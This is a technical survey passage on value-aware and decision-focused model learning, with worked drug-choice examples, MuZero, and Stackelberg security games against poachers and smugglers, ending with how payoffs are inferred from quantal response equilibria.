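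| Drug A | Cured | Cured, hearing loss | Still ill | Log-likelihood lost per patient | Predicted worth | Drug chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 8.0 | A |
| Mild model | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 8.0 | A |
| Pessimistic model | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6.4 | B |

The mild model confuses two next states of equal value, so its value-aware loss is zero. It leads to the right drug, although its likelihood is much lower than the pessimistic model's. The pessimistic model has a value-aware loss of $1.6^2 = 2.56$ and leads to drug B, which gives a regret of 1.

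A model with a high enough likelihood still has a small error in expected value. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), repeats an argument from the earlier paper that this error is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ times the largest value, where $D$ is the lost log-likelihood. The bound can be very loose. For the mild model it is 8.2, while the actual error is 0. In Farahmand's extreme example, every state has the same value, so no error in the transitions matters.

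The value function $V$ is unknown before planning, so the 2017 method minimizes the loss for the worst value function in a chosen set, which can be a hard optimization problem. The 2018 method instead fits the model to the current value function, uses the model to update that function, and repeats.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a small error in the predicted state can also cause a large error in value if the value function changes sharply nearby. It also notes that value-aware losses had worked poorly with deep networks despite their theoretical appeal. Its method keeps the ordinary squared prediction error but rescales it according to how steeply the value function changes.

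### A bias toward certainty

Computing the expected value exactly means averaging over every next state the model allows, so programs often sample next states from the model instead. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that sampling can give a wrong model a lower loss than the true one. They call a loss with this flaw uncalibrated.

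If $\mu$ is the true expected value, $\hat\mu$ the model's expected value and $\hat s$ a single next state drawn from the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s) - \mu)^2\big] = (\hat\mu - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}\big(V(\hat s)\big).$$

The variance term penalizes the model for predicting that outcomes are uncertain, even when they are. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that drug A cures the infection, with or without hearing loss. The true value is 0.8, but the loss is $(10q-8)^2 + 100q(1-q) = 64 - 60q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. (The randomness of real patients' outcomes only adds a constant.) For drug B the loss is $49 - 40q$, which is also lowest at $q = 1$. A learner that had to predict outcomes for both drugs would predict that both always work, and the planner could no longer distinguish between them.

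Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. This is possible because a model can produce as many outcomes as needed, unlike a real patient.

The correction isn't enough for the loss used in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, if the model's predictions are random. That loss also trains the value function, by comparing the value of a predicted next state with a value estimated from the real one. Even with a perfect model of drug A, a predicted cure will sometimes be paired with a real failure, so the best fit gives both outcomes their average value of 8. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately.

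MuZero avoids the problem by predicting a single next state, so there is no variance to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity assumptions, a single state can have the right expected value even when the environment is random. For drug A, that state would need a value of 8, and no patient is ever in such a state.

In tests on 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except where transitions were almost deterministic. On harder tasks, correcting a MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of a simulated humanoid but made less difference for a simulated dog. Like the method of Wang and colleagues, these agents kept some ordinary prediction in their objective, through a second loss for predicting the next state's internal representation. Without this second loss, the value-aware loss achieved little on the humanoid tasks.

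### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

The mild model is acceptable for one way of valuing the outcomes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this dependence precise. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, a planner repeatedly computes the update

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \beta\, v(s')\big],$$

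where $a$ comes from the policy and $s'$ from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair of policy and function in those sets. Within those sets a planner can't tell them apart, so one may choose whichever is easier to learn.

In the drug example, a model of drug A consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so two of them are free and the possible models fill a triangle. Matching the values (10, 10, 0) fixes the probability of continued illness at 0.2. The acceptable models then form a line, with one model for each way of dividing the remaining 0.8 between the two kinds of cure. The mild model is on this line. If the model must also match the values (10, 2, 0), only the true probabilities are acceptable.

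The choice of policies matters in the same way. If every policy in the set prescribes drug B, the predictions for drug A are unconstrained. Grimm and colleagues show that one policy per action is enough to cover all policies, and that adding a function changes nothing if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. For known rewards, $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ policies and $k$ functions, with no redundancy among them, the set of acceptable transition models has at most

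$$|S|\,\big(|S|\,|A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions. When $m = |A|$ and $k = |S|$, this is zero and only the true model remains.

Value equivalence is therefore most useful to an agent that cannot represent the true model and needs only a limited set of policies and values. Grimm and colleagues tested this by restricting the capacity of models in small navigation and control tasks. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to maximize likelihood, especially when capacity was most restricted.

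They also suggest that MuZero learns a model of this kind. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies not seen in training, which limited how much planning could improve on the current policy. MuZero still works partly because its search favors actions that are likely under its current policy, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

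### The same model under a new goal

Now suppose the doctor's next patient is a musician, for whom a cure with hearing loss is worth 2 instead of 10. The drugs work as before.

| Model of drug A | Worth under old goal | Drug chosen | Worth under new goal | Drug chosen | Regret under new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8.0 | A | 5.6 | B | 0 |
| Mild model | 8.0 | A | 7.6 | A | 1.4 |
| Pessimistic model | 6.4 | B | 4.5 | B | 0 |

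The mild model now leads to the wrong drug. More data would not have prevented this, because the model's loss under the old goal was already zero. The records included cases of hearing loss, but failing to predict them did not increase that loss. The pessimistic model leads to the right drug under the new goal partly by luck, because it undervalues drug A under both goals. A later section covers the reverse problem, a reward model that fails when the dynamics change.

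Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, studied this failure with medical uses in mind, where one clinic may care most about shrinking a tumor and another about side effects. Many models may do equally well under the training reward, so they propose choosing among them by how well they do under other rewards. Their method maximizes the average return over a range of rewards while keeping the return under the training reward above a set level. It computes the gradient by implicit differentiation through the planner, once for each reward on a grid.

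They illustrate the problem with an agent that moves in a two-dimensional plane, by 1.5 along one axis or by 5 along the other. The model has a single number for both step lengths, so it can't be right about both. The training reward depends only on the first axis, and decision-focused training settles near 1.5. The new rewards also depend partly on the second axis, which has a cliff at 13. From position 10 on that axis, a planner using the decision-focused model predicts that the next step will end safely at 11.5, but the agent lands at 15. Maximum likelihood gives a step length of 3.25, which predicts the fall but overestimates movement along the first axis. In the experiment, the likelihood model transferred better than the decision-focused one, and the robust method did better than both with almost no loss under the training reward.

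Their cancer simulator gave a similar result. The models were linear, and the reward weighed tumor shrinkage against drug concentration. When treatment was limited to four to six doses, planning with the robust model reduced tumor diameter by about 35%, compared with about 20% for the decision-focused model. With more doses, both reached about 50%. Several decision-focused models had similar returns under the training reward but performed very differently under the other rewards, so performance after a change of reward depended on which of these models training produced.

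The robust model was still inaccurate. Its typical error in predicting drug concentration was 1.70, compared with 3.94 for the decision-focused model and 0.14 for maximum likelihood. It overestimated how much drug would remain in the body late in treatment, which made the planner withhold doses when side effects mattered. Sharma and colleagues favor simple models partly because clinicians can inspect them, but a clinician who read this model's coefficients as facts about the drug would be misled.

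The robust model also did better on records of 5,939 intensive-care stays, although these results were off-policy estimates with the weaknesses described earlier. The method requires someone to specify the range of possible rewards in advance, and it offers no protection outside that range. An ordinary decision-focused model has no useful theoretical guarantee there either. For any reward other than the training one, the error bound of Sharma and colleagues is $\beta r_{\max}/(1-\beta)^2$. With a discount factor $\beta$ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 90, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 10.

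### Enough goals can reveal the dynamics

Training on more goals should narrow the set of acceptable models. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out how many goals are needed. They start from an agent's action values, the total reward it expects after each action, and look for transitions that would make those values consistent. In a maze with one exit, the action values show whether a step leads closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to.

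Such ties are special cases. With finitely many states and no randomness, exact action values for a single generic reward function determine every transition, because no two states look alike. If transitions are random, the theorem requires as many suitable reward functions as there are states. (Two were enough for drug A because the three probabilities must sum to 1.)

In versions of a small four-room maze, Letcher and colleagues needed 1 goal to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when movement was deterministic, 4 when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four positions and extracted a model from its action values. Policies trained only in that model were close to optimal for new goals involving the arm's speed, which the agent had never been rewarded for. So training on values can produce a model that works for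 more than one goal. But the proofs assume that the learned values are accurate and that the extracted model can represent the dynamics, whereas Sharma and colleagues deliberately used models that could not represent them.

The usual alternative is to learn the dynamics without reference to any goal. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents this as a main advantage of world models, since one model can serve many tasks when only the reward changes. In practice, this reuse also depends on the training data. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested such models on new goals that combined familiar states and actions in ways rare in the expert demonstrations used for training. A model trained on pushing a T-shaped block did poorly when the task was to avoid the block, even though this requires only ordinary movement. Narrow demonstrations, like a value-aware loss, can prevent a model from learning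 part of the dynamics.

### Training a simulator to rank policies

*DT²* trains a simulator, or digital twin, to rank candidate policies under a single known reward. In one of its examples, a quantity changes at each step by $a - a^3$, where $a$ is the action, but the simulator can only represent a change of $ba$. The recorded actions are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and least squares gives a slope $b$ of about −0.35. The goal is to make the quantity large, and the three candidate policies always take the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, respectively. The best candidate is 0.58, which really adds about 0.39 per step, but the fitted simulator ranks it last. Training on the ranking makes the slope positive and puts the three in the right order. However, the positive slope ranks the actions −1.2 and 1.2 in the wrong order, while the negative slope would have ranked them correctly.

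Real policy values are usually unknown, so the method estimates them from records. For each candidate it fits a value function by minimizing the Bellman error on those records. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the estimated difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, and $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in the simulator, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = 1 - \text{average over pairs of } \tanh(\Delta_{ij}/\alpha)\,\tanh(\hat\Delta_{ij}/\alpha).$$

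The loss is low when the differences have the same sign, and nearly tied pairs contribute little to it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how smooth the loss is. In the main experiments, this loss had a weight of 0.1 and ordinary prediction error a weight of 0.9.

The main tests used six simulated control tasks, five types of neural network and six candidate policies per task. A separate test used a cancer simulator with five treatment plans, and then 11 policies not used in training.

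| Measure | Trained on prediction | Trained partly on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret, control tasks | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Average rank correlation, control tasks | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Average squared prediction error, control tasks | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Regret, cancer treatment plans | 59.6 | 27.0 |
| Regret, unseen cancer policies | 95.9 | 49.3 |

Average regret on the control tasks fell by 54%, while prediction error rose by 17%. The result for unseen policies is encouraging but uncertain, because both averages have standard errors of about 18.

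If the only aim is to pick a policy, the estimated values may be enough without a simulator. Picking policies directly from these values gave lower regret than using the ranking-trained simulator on three of the six control tasks and higher regret on the other three, even though the simulator used its best network type on each task. But a simulator lets people look at the simulated course of a treatment and reject a plan for reasons that the reward leaves out.

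But the ranking loss accounts only for outcomes the reward includes. In the drug example, if the reward ignored hearing loss, the ranking loss would not train the simulator to predict it. A doctor checking for that side effect would be relying on what the simulator learned from the ordinary prediction loss. The main experiments and the cancer study used the same reward for training and testing, including in the test on unseen policies, so they don't show how well the simulators would rank treatments for a patient with different priorities.

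## How is an attacker's behavior learned for the defender's benefit?

Perrault and colleagues developed game-focused learning for opponents who look for weak points in the defender's plan, as poachers do with patrol plans.

### Coverage and response

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards for all her targets and picks at random which ones to protect each day. Her strategy comes down to a coverage probability $p_i$ for each target $i$. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, though not the day's assignments, and then chooses a target. If a guard is there, both players get 0. Otherwise the attacker gains something and the defender gets $u_d(i)$, which is zero or negative. Her expected utility is

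$$\text{DEU}(p;q)=\sum_i (1-p_i)\,q_i(p)\,u_d(i),$$

where $q_i(p)$ is the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$ when the coverage is $p$. The defender knows her own losses $u_d$ (a machine that has to learn a person's goals lacks the equivalent, as a later section explains). What she has to learn is $q$.

A perfectly rational attacker chooses the target with the highest expected gain. Real people are less consistent, so researchers often assume quantal response, in which the probability of an attack is proportional to the exponential of a constant times the expected gain. Perrault and colleagues use a variant called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR:

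$$q_i(p)=\frac{e^{\,w p_i+\phi(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,w p_j+\phi(y_j)}}.$$

Here $y_i$ stands for the features of target $i$, such as its animal count and its distance from the edge of the park, and $\phi$ turns them into a score for the target's attractiveness. The negative number $w$ measures how strongly coverage deters attacks. With $w=-4$, raising a target's coverage by 0.25 cuts the odds of an attack there, relative to any other target, by 63%.

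A neural network learns $\phi$ from recorded attacks. Two-stage learning trains it to minimize cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood of those attacks), while game-focused learning trains it to maximize the defender's expected utility from the resulting coverage. Both methods treat $w$ as known, because a defender who has varied her coverage of the same targets can estimate $w$ from fairly little data.

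### Two errors of the same size

Perrault and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns two targets, one guard and a rational attacker. Suppose the attacker values the targets at 0.6 and 0.4, and a successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The defender does best by making the attacker almost indifferent between the targets, so she covers each with a probability equal to its estimated value. The table shows the result for several wrong estimates.

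| Estimated values | Attacker's expected gain, first target | Second target | Target attacked | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 | second | 0.70 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | first | 0.50 |
| 0.61, 0.39 | 0.234 | 0.244 | second | 0.61 |
| 0.59, 0.41 | 0.246 | 0.236 | first | 0.41 |

The first two estimates have the same squared error, but the defender loses 0.7 with one and 0.5 with the other. The attacker attacks whichever target the defender has underrated. If that is the more valuable target, it still has at least as much coverage as the other, so the attack fails more often. In general, if the attacker's values are $z_0 \ge z_1$ with a sum of 1 and the estimate is off by a small enough $\epsilon$, the two possible losses are $z_0+\epsilon$ and $z_1+\epsilon$.

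The preference reverses if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from each successful attack. The estimate (0.7, 0.3) then leads to a loss of 0.28, and (0.5, 0.5) to a loss of 0.30. Which error is better therefore depends on the defender's losses, which the likelihood does not include.

Perrault and colleagues write that the gap between the best and worst models of a given error closes as the error shrinks, which is true when the players' payoffs are opposite. With equal losses, the gap stays at $z_0-z_1$, or 0.2 here, no matter how small the error is. The best coverage lies exactly where the attacker switches targets, so an estimate slightly on the wrong side is much worse than one slightly on the right side. A noisier attacker would switch gradually, so the defender's payoff would change gradually with the estimate instead of jumping.

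### Responses to patrols that nobody has tried

Training on the defender's utility requires estimating that utility for coverage the defender has never used. Importance sampling can't provide the estimate because the attacker reacts to the coverage probabilities themselves, and the records of a typical game contain only one set of them.

Perrault and colleagues use the behavioral model to fill the gap. Suppose a single ranger covered sites A and B equally, and the records show 80 attacks on A and 20 on B. Since the coverage was equal, the difference in attractiveness must be $\ln(80/20)=1.39$. With $w=-4$, the SUQR formula then gives the attackers' response to any other coverage. The last column is calculated assuming a loss of 1 for a successful attack at either site.

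| Coverage of A and B | Share of attacks on A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (recorded) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A planner who treated the recorded 80% as fixed would send the ranger to A every day and expect a loss of 0.2. The actual loss would be 0.93, because almost all the poachers would move to B.

The calculation works only because the attacker is inconsistent. If a rational attacker had gone to A all 100 times, the learner could tell from the records that he preferred A at that coverage, but not by how much. The attacker's behavior must also split into an effect of coverage and an effect of the target, so that the learner can remove the first and keep the second. Most models of imperfectly rational attackers have this property, as Perrault and colleagues point out, but real attackers may not.

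Sparse records cause another problem. If a game has 24 targets and five recorded attacks, at least 19 targets have none. Taken literally, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives those targets zero probability of attack under any coverage, so the training score for that game includes no penalty for leaving them uncovered. Averaging over many games should reduce the problem, since attackers struck similar targets in some of them.

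### Differentiating a problem with several optima

Training also requires knowing how the best coverage changes with the prediction. Earlier work on decision-focused learning had relied on convex planning problems or convex substitutes for them. But the defender's problem against a noisy attacker generally isn't convex, so a solver may return one of several local optima.

Perrault and colleagues replace the problem with a quadratic one around the solver's answer. Let $f$ be the negative of the defender's utility under the predicted model and $x^*$ the coverage that the solver returns. The substitute problem is

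$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,x^\top Q\,x + x^\top c,\qquad Q=\nabla^2 f(x^*),\quad c=\nabla f(x^*)-Qx^*,$$

under the same limits on coverage. It has the same slope and curvature as the original at $x^*$, and therefore the same solution. It is also convex if $f$ curves upward there, and standard methods can then differentiate its optimality conditions. Perrault and colleagues prove that this gives the correct derivative of the local optimum except in a negligible set of cases. In the two-site example, raising the estimated difference in attractiveness by 0.1 moves the best coverage of A from 0.590 to 0.597. The derivative describes only the optimum that the solver found, so it gives no warning if a slightly different prediction would make another optimum better.

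### Simulated attackers and human ones

Perrault and colleagues first tested the method on simulated SUQR attackers, with 8 or 24 targets, 100 features per target, 50 training games and five attacks per game. They compared it with an ordinary two-stage model, a two-stage model tuned for small data sets, and a defender who assumed all targets were equally attractive.

Game-focused learning gave the highest utility in most settings, but the tuned two-stage model caught up as the problem became easier. With 8 targets, the difference was significant up to 10 attacks per game ($p = 0.018$) but not at 12 ($p = 0.22$). With 24 targets, the difference had disappeared by 14 attacks. When targets had few features, the tuned two-stage model did better. The difference was also not significant with 24 targets and only 10 or 25 training games, so the case for game-focused learning with very little data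 is less clear than the paper's summary suggests.

The second test used recorded choices by people who had played the attacker in an earlier experiment. There were 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24, and each had 30 to 45 attacks. Varying the number of attacks available for training, Perrault and colleagues found gains over the tuned two-stage model of up to 28% with 8 targets and 66% with 24. The defender's utility is a loss, so these percentages seem to refer to the improvement over the defender who assumes equal attractiveness. They do not mean that the defender lost 66% less. An appendix gives the p-values for the comparison:

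| Attacks per training game | 8 targets | 24 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.0040 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.0023 |

Neither of the headline gains, 28% at five attacks and 66% at one, reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perrault and colleagues call the 8-target result borderline, but most of the 8-target results are weaker than that. The evidence for 24 targets is much stronger, and there the two-stage model still did worse than the decision-focused one even with 30 attacks per game. In the simulations, a perfect model existed and could be learned from enough data, but people also responded to things the model didn't include, such as a target's position on the screen. This fits the earlier argument that training on decisions helps most when the model's form is wrong.

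However, Perrault and colleagues did not test the new coverage on people. They fitted SUQR to the attacks in the test games and used the fitted model to calculate the defender's utility under each defense. If people don't react to coverage as SUQR predicts, the training and test scores are wrong in the same way. With only 44 games of each size, repeated trials must reuse the same games, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results.

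### Where the errors fall

On the human data, the game-focused model had 2 to 20% higher cross-entropy than the two-stage model, even where the defender did much better with it. Better prediction, one of three explanations Perrault and colleagues considered, therefore doesn't account for the gains.

Another possible explanation was that the game-focused model handles uncertainty about the attacker better. If so, its advantage should have been largest where the two-stage model had a high cross-entropy, but in the simulations it was largest where the cross-entropy was low. This test is weaker than it looks, because cross-entropy is also high when the attacker's choices are very random, even if the model predicts their probabilities perfectly.

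Only one explanation for the game-focused model's advantage fit the results. The model predicted attacks more accurately on targets that contributed a lot to the defender's expected loss, and less accurately on the rest. The two-stage model's errors did not vary with a target's importance. The advantage was also larger when the attacker's values differed more between targets, consistent with the two-target theorems.

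### When accuracy is enough

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* analyzes how many recorded attacks a two-stage learner needs and when an accurate model guarantees a good defense. For a version of SUQR in which each of the $T$ targets has its own attractiveness, the number of attacks needed to come within $\alpha$ of the best model's log-likelihood, with probability $1-\delta$, grows at most in proportion to

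$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Going from 8 targets to 24 multiplies the second term by about four when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A more flexible model assumes only that the response doesn't change too sharply with coverage. Its bound replaces that term with $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$, so it needs an impossible amount of data when there are many targets.

The paper then uses the model's accuracy to bound the defender's loss of utility. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the error of the best model in the family and $\Delta=(\alpha+\epsilon^*)^{1/3}$. If payoffs are at most 1, planning with the learned model lowers the defender's utility by at most $2\sqrt2\,\Delta$, plus terms that depend on how close the recorded coverage comes to the relevant plans. Because of the cube root, the error must be very small for the bound to be useful. Even a total error of 0.001 gives $\Delta=0.1$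 and a possible loss of 0.28. On a year of poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 655 attacks, the models' errors in predicting attacks at each location were between 2.15 and 2.9 at the strictest confidence level, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's response changes smoothly with coverage, which excludes the rational attacker in the two-target example. Most importantly, the data must include enough examples close to the best plan and to the plan the defender ends up choosing. This requirement explains why accurate attacker models had led to poor defenses in earlier research. A model trained on thousands of attacks against a single patrol plan can predict those attacks very well without learning anything about other plans.

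Training on utility doesn't remove this limitation. Perrault and colleagues' method needs only one coverage per training game because SUQR predicts how attackers would respond to the others, but someone still has to vary coverage to estimate $w$. On the Ugandan records, the flexible model predicted the number of attacks at each location better than SUQR did, which suggests that real poachers may not follow the SUQR formula. SUQR did better on data from an online experiment, which were cleaner but also scarcer.

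Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, used no explicit attacker model and made no assumption about how the attacker makes choices. They trained a network to predict the defender's payoff directly from her strategy, then searched for a strategy with a high predicted payoff. But each game needed a new network, trained on 5,000 random strategies with exact expected payoffs. A simulator can produce such data, but park rangers would have to try thousands of patrol plans.

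### Smugglers on a network

A smuggler chooses a route instead of a single target, and the number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) avoids listing the routes by applying SUQR at each junction. The probability of moving from junction $u$ to junction $v$ is proportional to $\exp(-\omega x_{uv}+\Phi(v))$, where $x_{uv}$ is the probability of a checkpoint on that road, $\omega$ is the strength of deterrence and $\Phi(v)$ is the attractiveness of $v$. The full model also includes a term for risk further along the route, but the experiments leave it out. A neural network that passes information between neighboring junctions predicts $\Phi$. The journey is then a Markov chain that ends at a target or a checkpoint, so the defender's utility has an exact formula.

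The defender now has one decision for every road, so the matrix $Q$ in the quadratic problem takes a lot of computation. At each training step, Wang and colleagues therefore pick a random block of roads, hold the coverage of the others fixed and differentiate only with respect to the block's coverage. They prove that the result approximates the corresponding part of the full gradient, with an error that depends on how strongly the roads interact. They also add the two-stage loss, as in the MDP experiments, but reduce its weight by 5% after each pass through the data.

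Within 48 hours, the original method could handle networks of up to 40 junctions, and the block version could handle up to 80. Using blocks alone reduced utility somewhat, but with the two-stage loss added, the block version had significantly lower regret than two-stage learning on both kinds of network tested. This advantage grew with network size and with noise in the features. All the networks and smugglers were synthetic, and the smugglers followed the same junction-by-junction rule as the model.

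The defender here optimizes her actual utility without smoothing, so no small change in a correct prediction can improve her plan, and the gradient is zero at the true model. In the safe-or-risky example, the softmax planner's smoothing pushed even a perfect estimate toward exaggeration.

A later paper, *Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020), shrinks the planning problem by combining the roads into a tenth as many variables. The method learns this grouping together with the predictor. In network games, it trained much faster than the block method and led to lower regret. After training, the groups emphasized roads that separate the smugglers' starting points from their targets.

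### An attacker who knows more than the defender

Sometimes the defender understands how the attacker chooses but doesn't know what the targets are worth. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies a ranger who has to predict where elephants will be, while poachers already know. The ranger plans as if her prediction were right, but the poachers respond based on where the elephants actually are.

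Handina and colleagues prove that a less accurate prediction can give a player higher utility, and that in some games even a perfectly accurate prediction isn't the best one. This can happen because a wrong prediction can commit a player to a more aggressive action, which changes how the opponent responds. Suppose two electricity producers have no costs and face a price of 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16. If the first wrongly thinks the price is 18 minus total output, it commits to producing 6. The second knows the true price formula and cuts back to 3, so the price is 3 and the first earns 18. A defender who already plans as the first mover can't gain this way, because with the true values she would choose the best commitment anyway.

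In the experiments, the defender plans as the first mover. One game uses GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia, and the other uses passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. The attackers are simulated and rational. The results in the table are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Utility, elephants | Prediction error | Utility, subway | Prediction error |
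|---|---|---|---|---|
| On prediction | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.6 | 0.41 |
| On prediction, keeping only updates that raise utility | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.2 | 0.56 |
| On utility, through the planner | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.8 | 1.10 |
| Alternating between prediction and utility, with the same filter | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.6 | 0.74 |

The alternating method cut the defender's loss by 79% in the elephant game but only by 8% in the subway game. When training went through the planner alone, results varied widely in the elephant game, with a standard deviation of 0.48 across runs. The gradient treats the attacker's choice of target as fixed, so it doesn't capture what happens when the attacker switches targets. The rounds of ordinary prediction training move the model across those switching points, and the filter discards the moves that turn out badly.

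### Attackers who adapt to the model

SUQR attackers react to coverage according to a fixed rule. A real attacker may find out how the defender makes predictions and look for errors in them. A game-focused model makes its largest errors on targets that matter little under the attacker's recorded behavior, and those targets could become important if that behavior changes.

*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with the roles reversed. The learner is a smuggler who predicts road costs and takes the route with the lowest predicted cost. The opponent is a government that knows both the true costs and the smuggler's model, and can add delays that the smuggler sees. Suppose two routes have true costs of 3 and 5, and the smuggler predicts 3 and 9. The prediction leads to the right route, so decision-focused training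 does not correct it. If the government then adds a delay of 4 to the first route, the smuggler compares 7 with 9 and stays on that route, although the second would cost only 5.

In experiments on grids and a real road network, decision-focused learning often did worse than two-stage learning once the opponent could interfere. Hartmann and Naghizadeh restored its advantage by adding delays to the training problems, so that the model had to predict more of the cost differences correctly. Random delays worked about as well as worst-case ones on small networks. On large networks with few delays, random choices tend to miss the roads that matter, so searching for the worst case can be more effective, though it takes more computation. This method assumes that the kinds of interference to expect are known, much as robust training for new rewards required a range of possible rewards.

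An attacker can also mislead the learner through the training data, because he chooses the attacks that are recorded. A poacher might raid one site for a season to draw the rangers there and then move to another. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) proves that such deception can be profitable with the roles again reversed, so that the leader deceives the follower. In a certain class of repeated games, a leader can do better by manipulating the rewards the follower learns from than by playing the standard Stackelberg strategy. According to *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), most models of diverse attackers leave out deliberate changes in attackers' capabilities. Perrault and colleagues assume that the training and test games come from the same distribution and that the attacker's rule is the same in both, so their results don't cover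 an attacker who changes his behavior because the defender is learning from it.

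## How are the payoffs of other players inferred from equilibrium play?

The attackers in the previous section respond to the defender's coverage by a fixed formula. In many contests, however, both sides adapt to each other, so each side's behavior also depends on the other's payoffs. In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) therefore infer the payoffs from records of how people play, using two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

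### A game solver inside a network

A neural network takes the context, such as temperature and rainfall in an anti-poaching game, and predicts a payoff matrix $P$. The entry $P_{ij}$ is what the row player loses to the column player when they choose actions $i$ and $j$. A solver then computes the two players' action probabilities, $u$ and $v$. Training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, and the gradient passes back through the solver to the network.

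The solver looks for a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds imperfectly to the other's equally imperfect play:

$$u_i = \frac{e^{-(Pv)_i/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{-(Pv)_k/\lambda}},\qquad v_j = \frac{e^{(P^\top u)_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{(P^\top u)_k/\lambda}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how erratic the players are. Play becomes random as $\lambda$ grows and approaches a Nash equilibrium as $\lambda$ approaches zero. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The 2018 paper sets $\lambda$ to 1 throughout.

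A Nash equilibrium would be hard to train through. It often gives some actions a probability of zero, so one record of such an action makes the likelihood zero. A game may also have several Nash equilibria, and a small change in payoffs can make the solution jump. The quantal response equilibrium has none of these problems, because it is the solution of

$$\min_u \max_v\; u^\top P v + \lambda\sum_i u_i\ln u_i - \lambda\sum_j v_j\ln v_j.$$

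The logarithmic terms favor more random strategies and keep every probability above zero. They also make the objective strictly convex in $u$ and strictly concave in $v$, so the solution is unique and varies smoothly with $P$.

Implicit differentiation gives the gradient. With $\lambda = 1$ and multipliers $\mu$ and $\nu$ that make the probabilities sum to 1, the solution satisfies

$$Pv + \ln u + 1 + \mu\mathbf{1} = 0,\qquad P^\top u - \ln v - 1 + \nu\mathbf{1} = 0.$$

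Differentiating these conditions gives a linear system with the matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} \text{diag}(1/u) & P & \mathbf{1} & 0\\ P^\top & -\text{diag}(1/v) & 0 & \mathbf{1}\\ \mathbf{1}^\top & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & \mathbf{1}^\top & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

For any loss $L$ that depends on the predicted play, the learner solves $My = -(\nabla_u L, \nabla_v L, 0, 0)$ once and gets the gradient for every payoff at the same time:

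$$\nabla_P L = y_u v^\top + u\,y_v^\top.$$

### From action frequencies back to payoffs

Suppose a guard protects one of two warehouses, A and B, each night and a thief breaks into one of them. The thief gains $R_A$ or $R_B$ at an unguarded warehouse and nothing at a guarded one, and the owner loses what the thief gains. Over many nights, the guard is at A 80% of the time and the thief goes to A 50% of the time. We want to infer $R_A$ and $R_B$ from these frequencies.

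Taking logarithms of the equilibrium conditions turns them into linear equations. The thief's log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the expected gains, and the guard's equal the difference between the expected losses:

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0.2R_A - 0.8R_B,\qquad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 0.5R_A - 0.5R_B.$$

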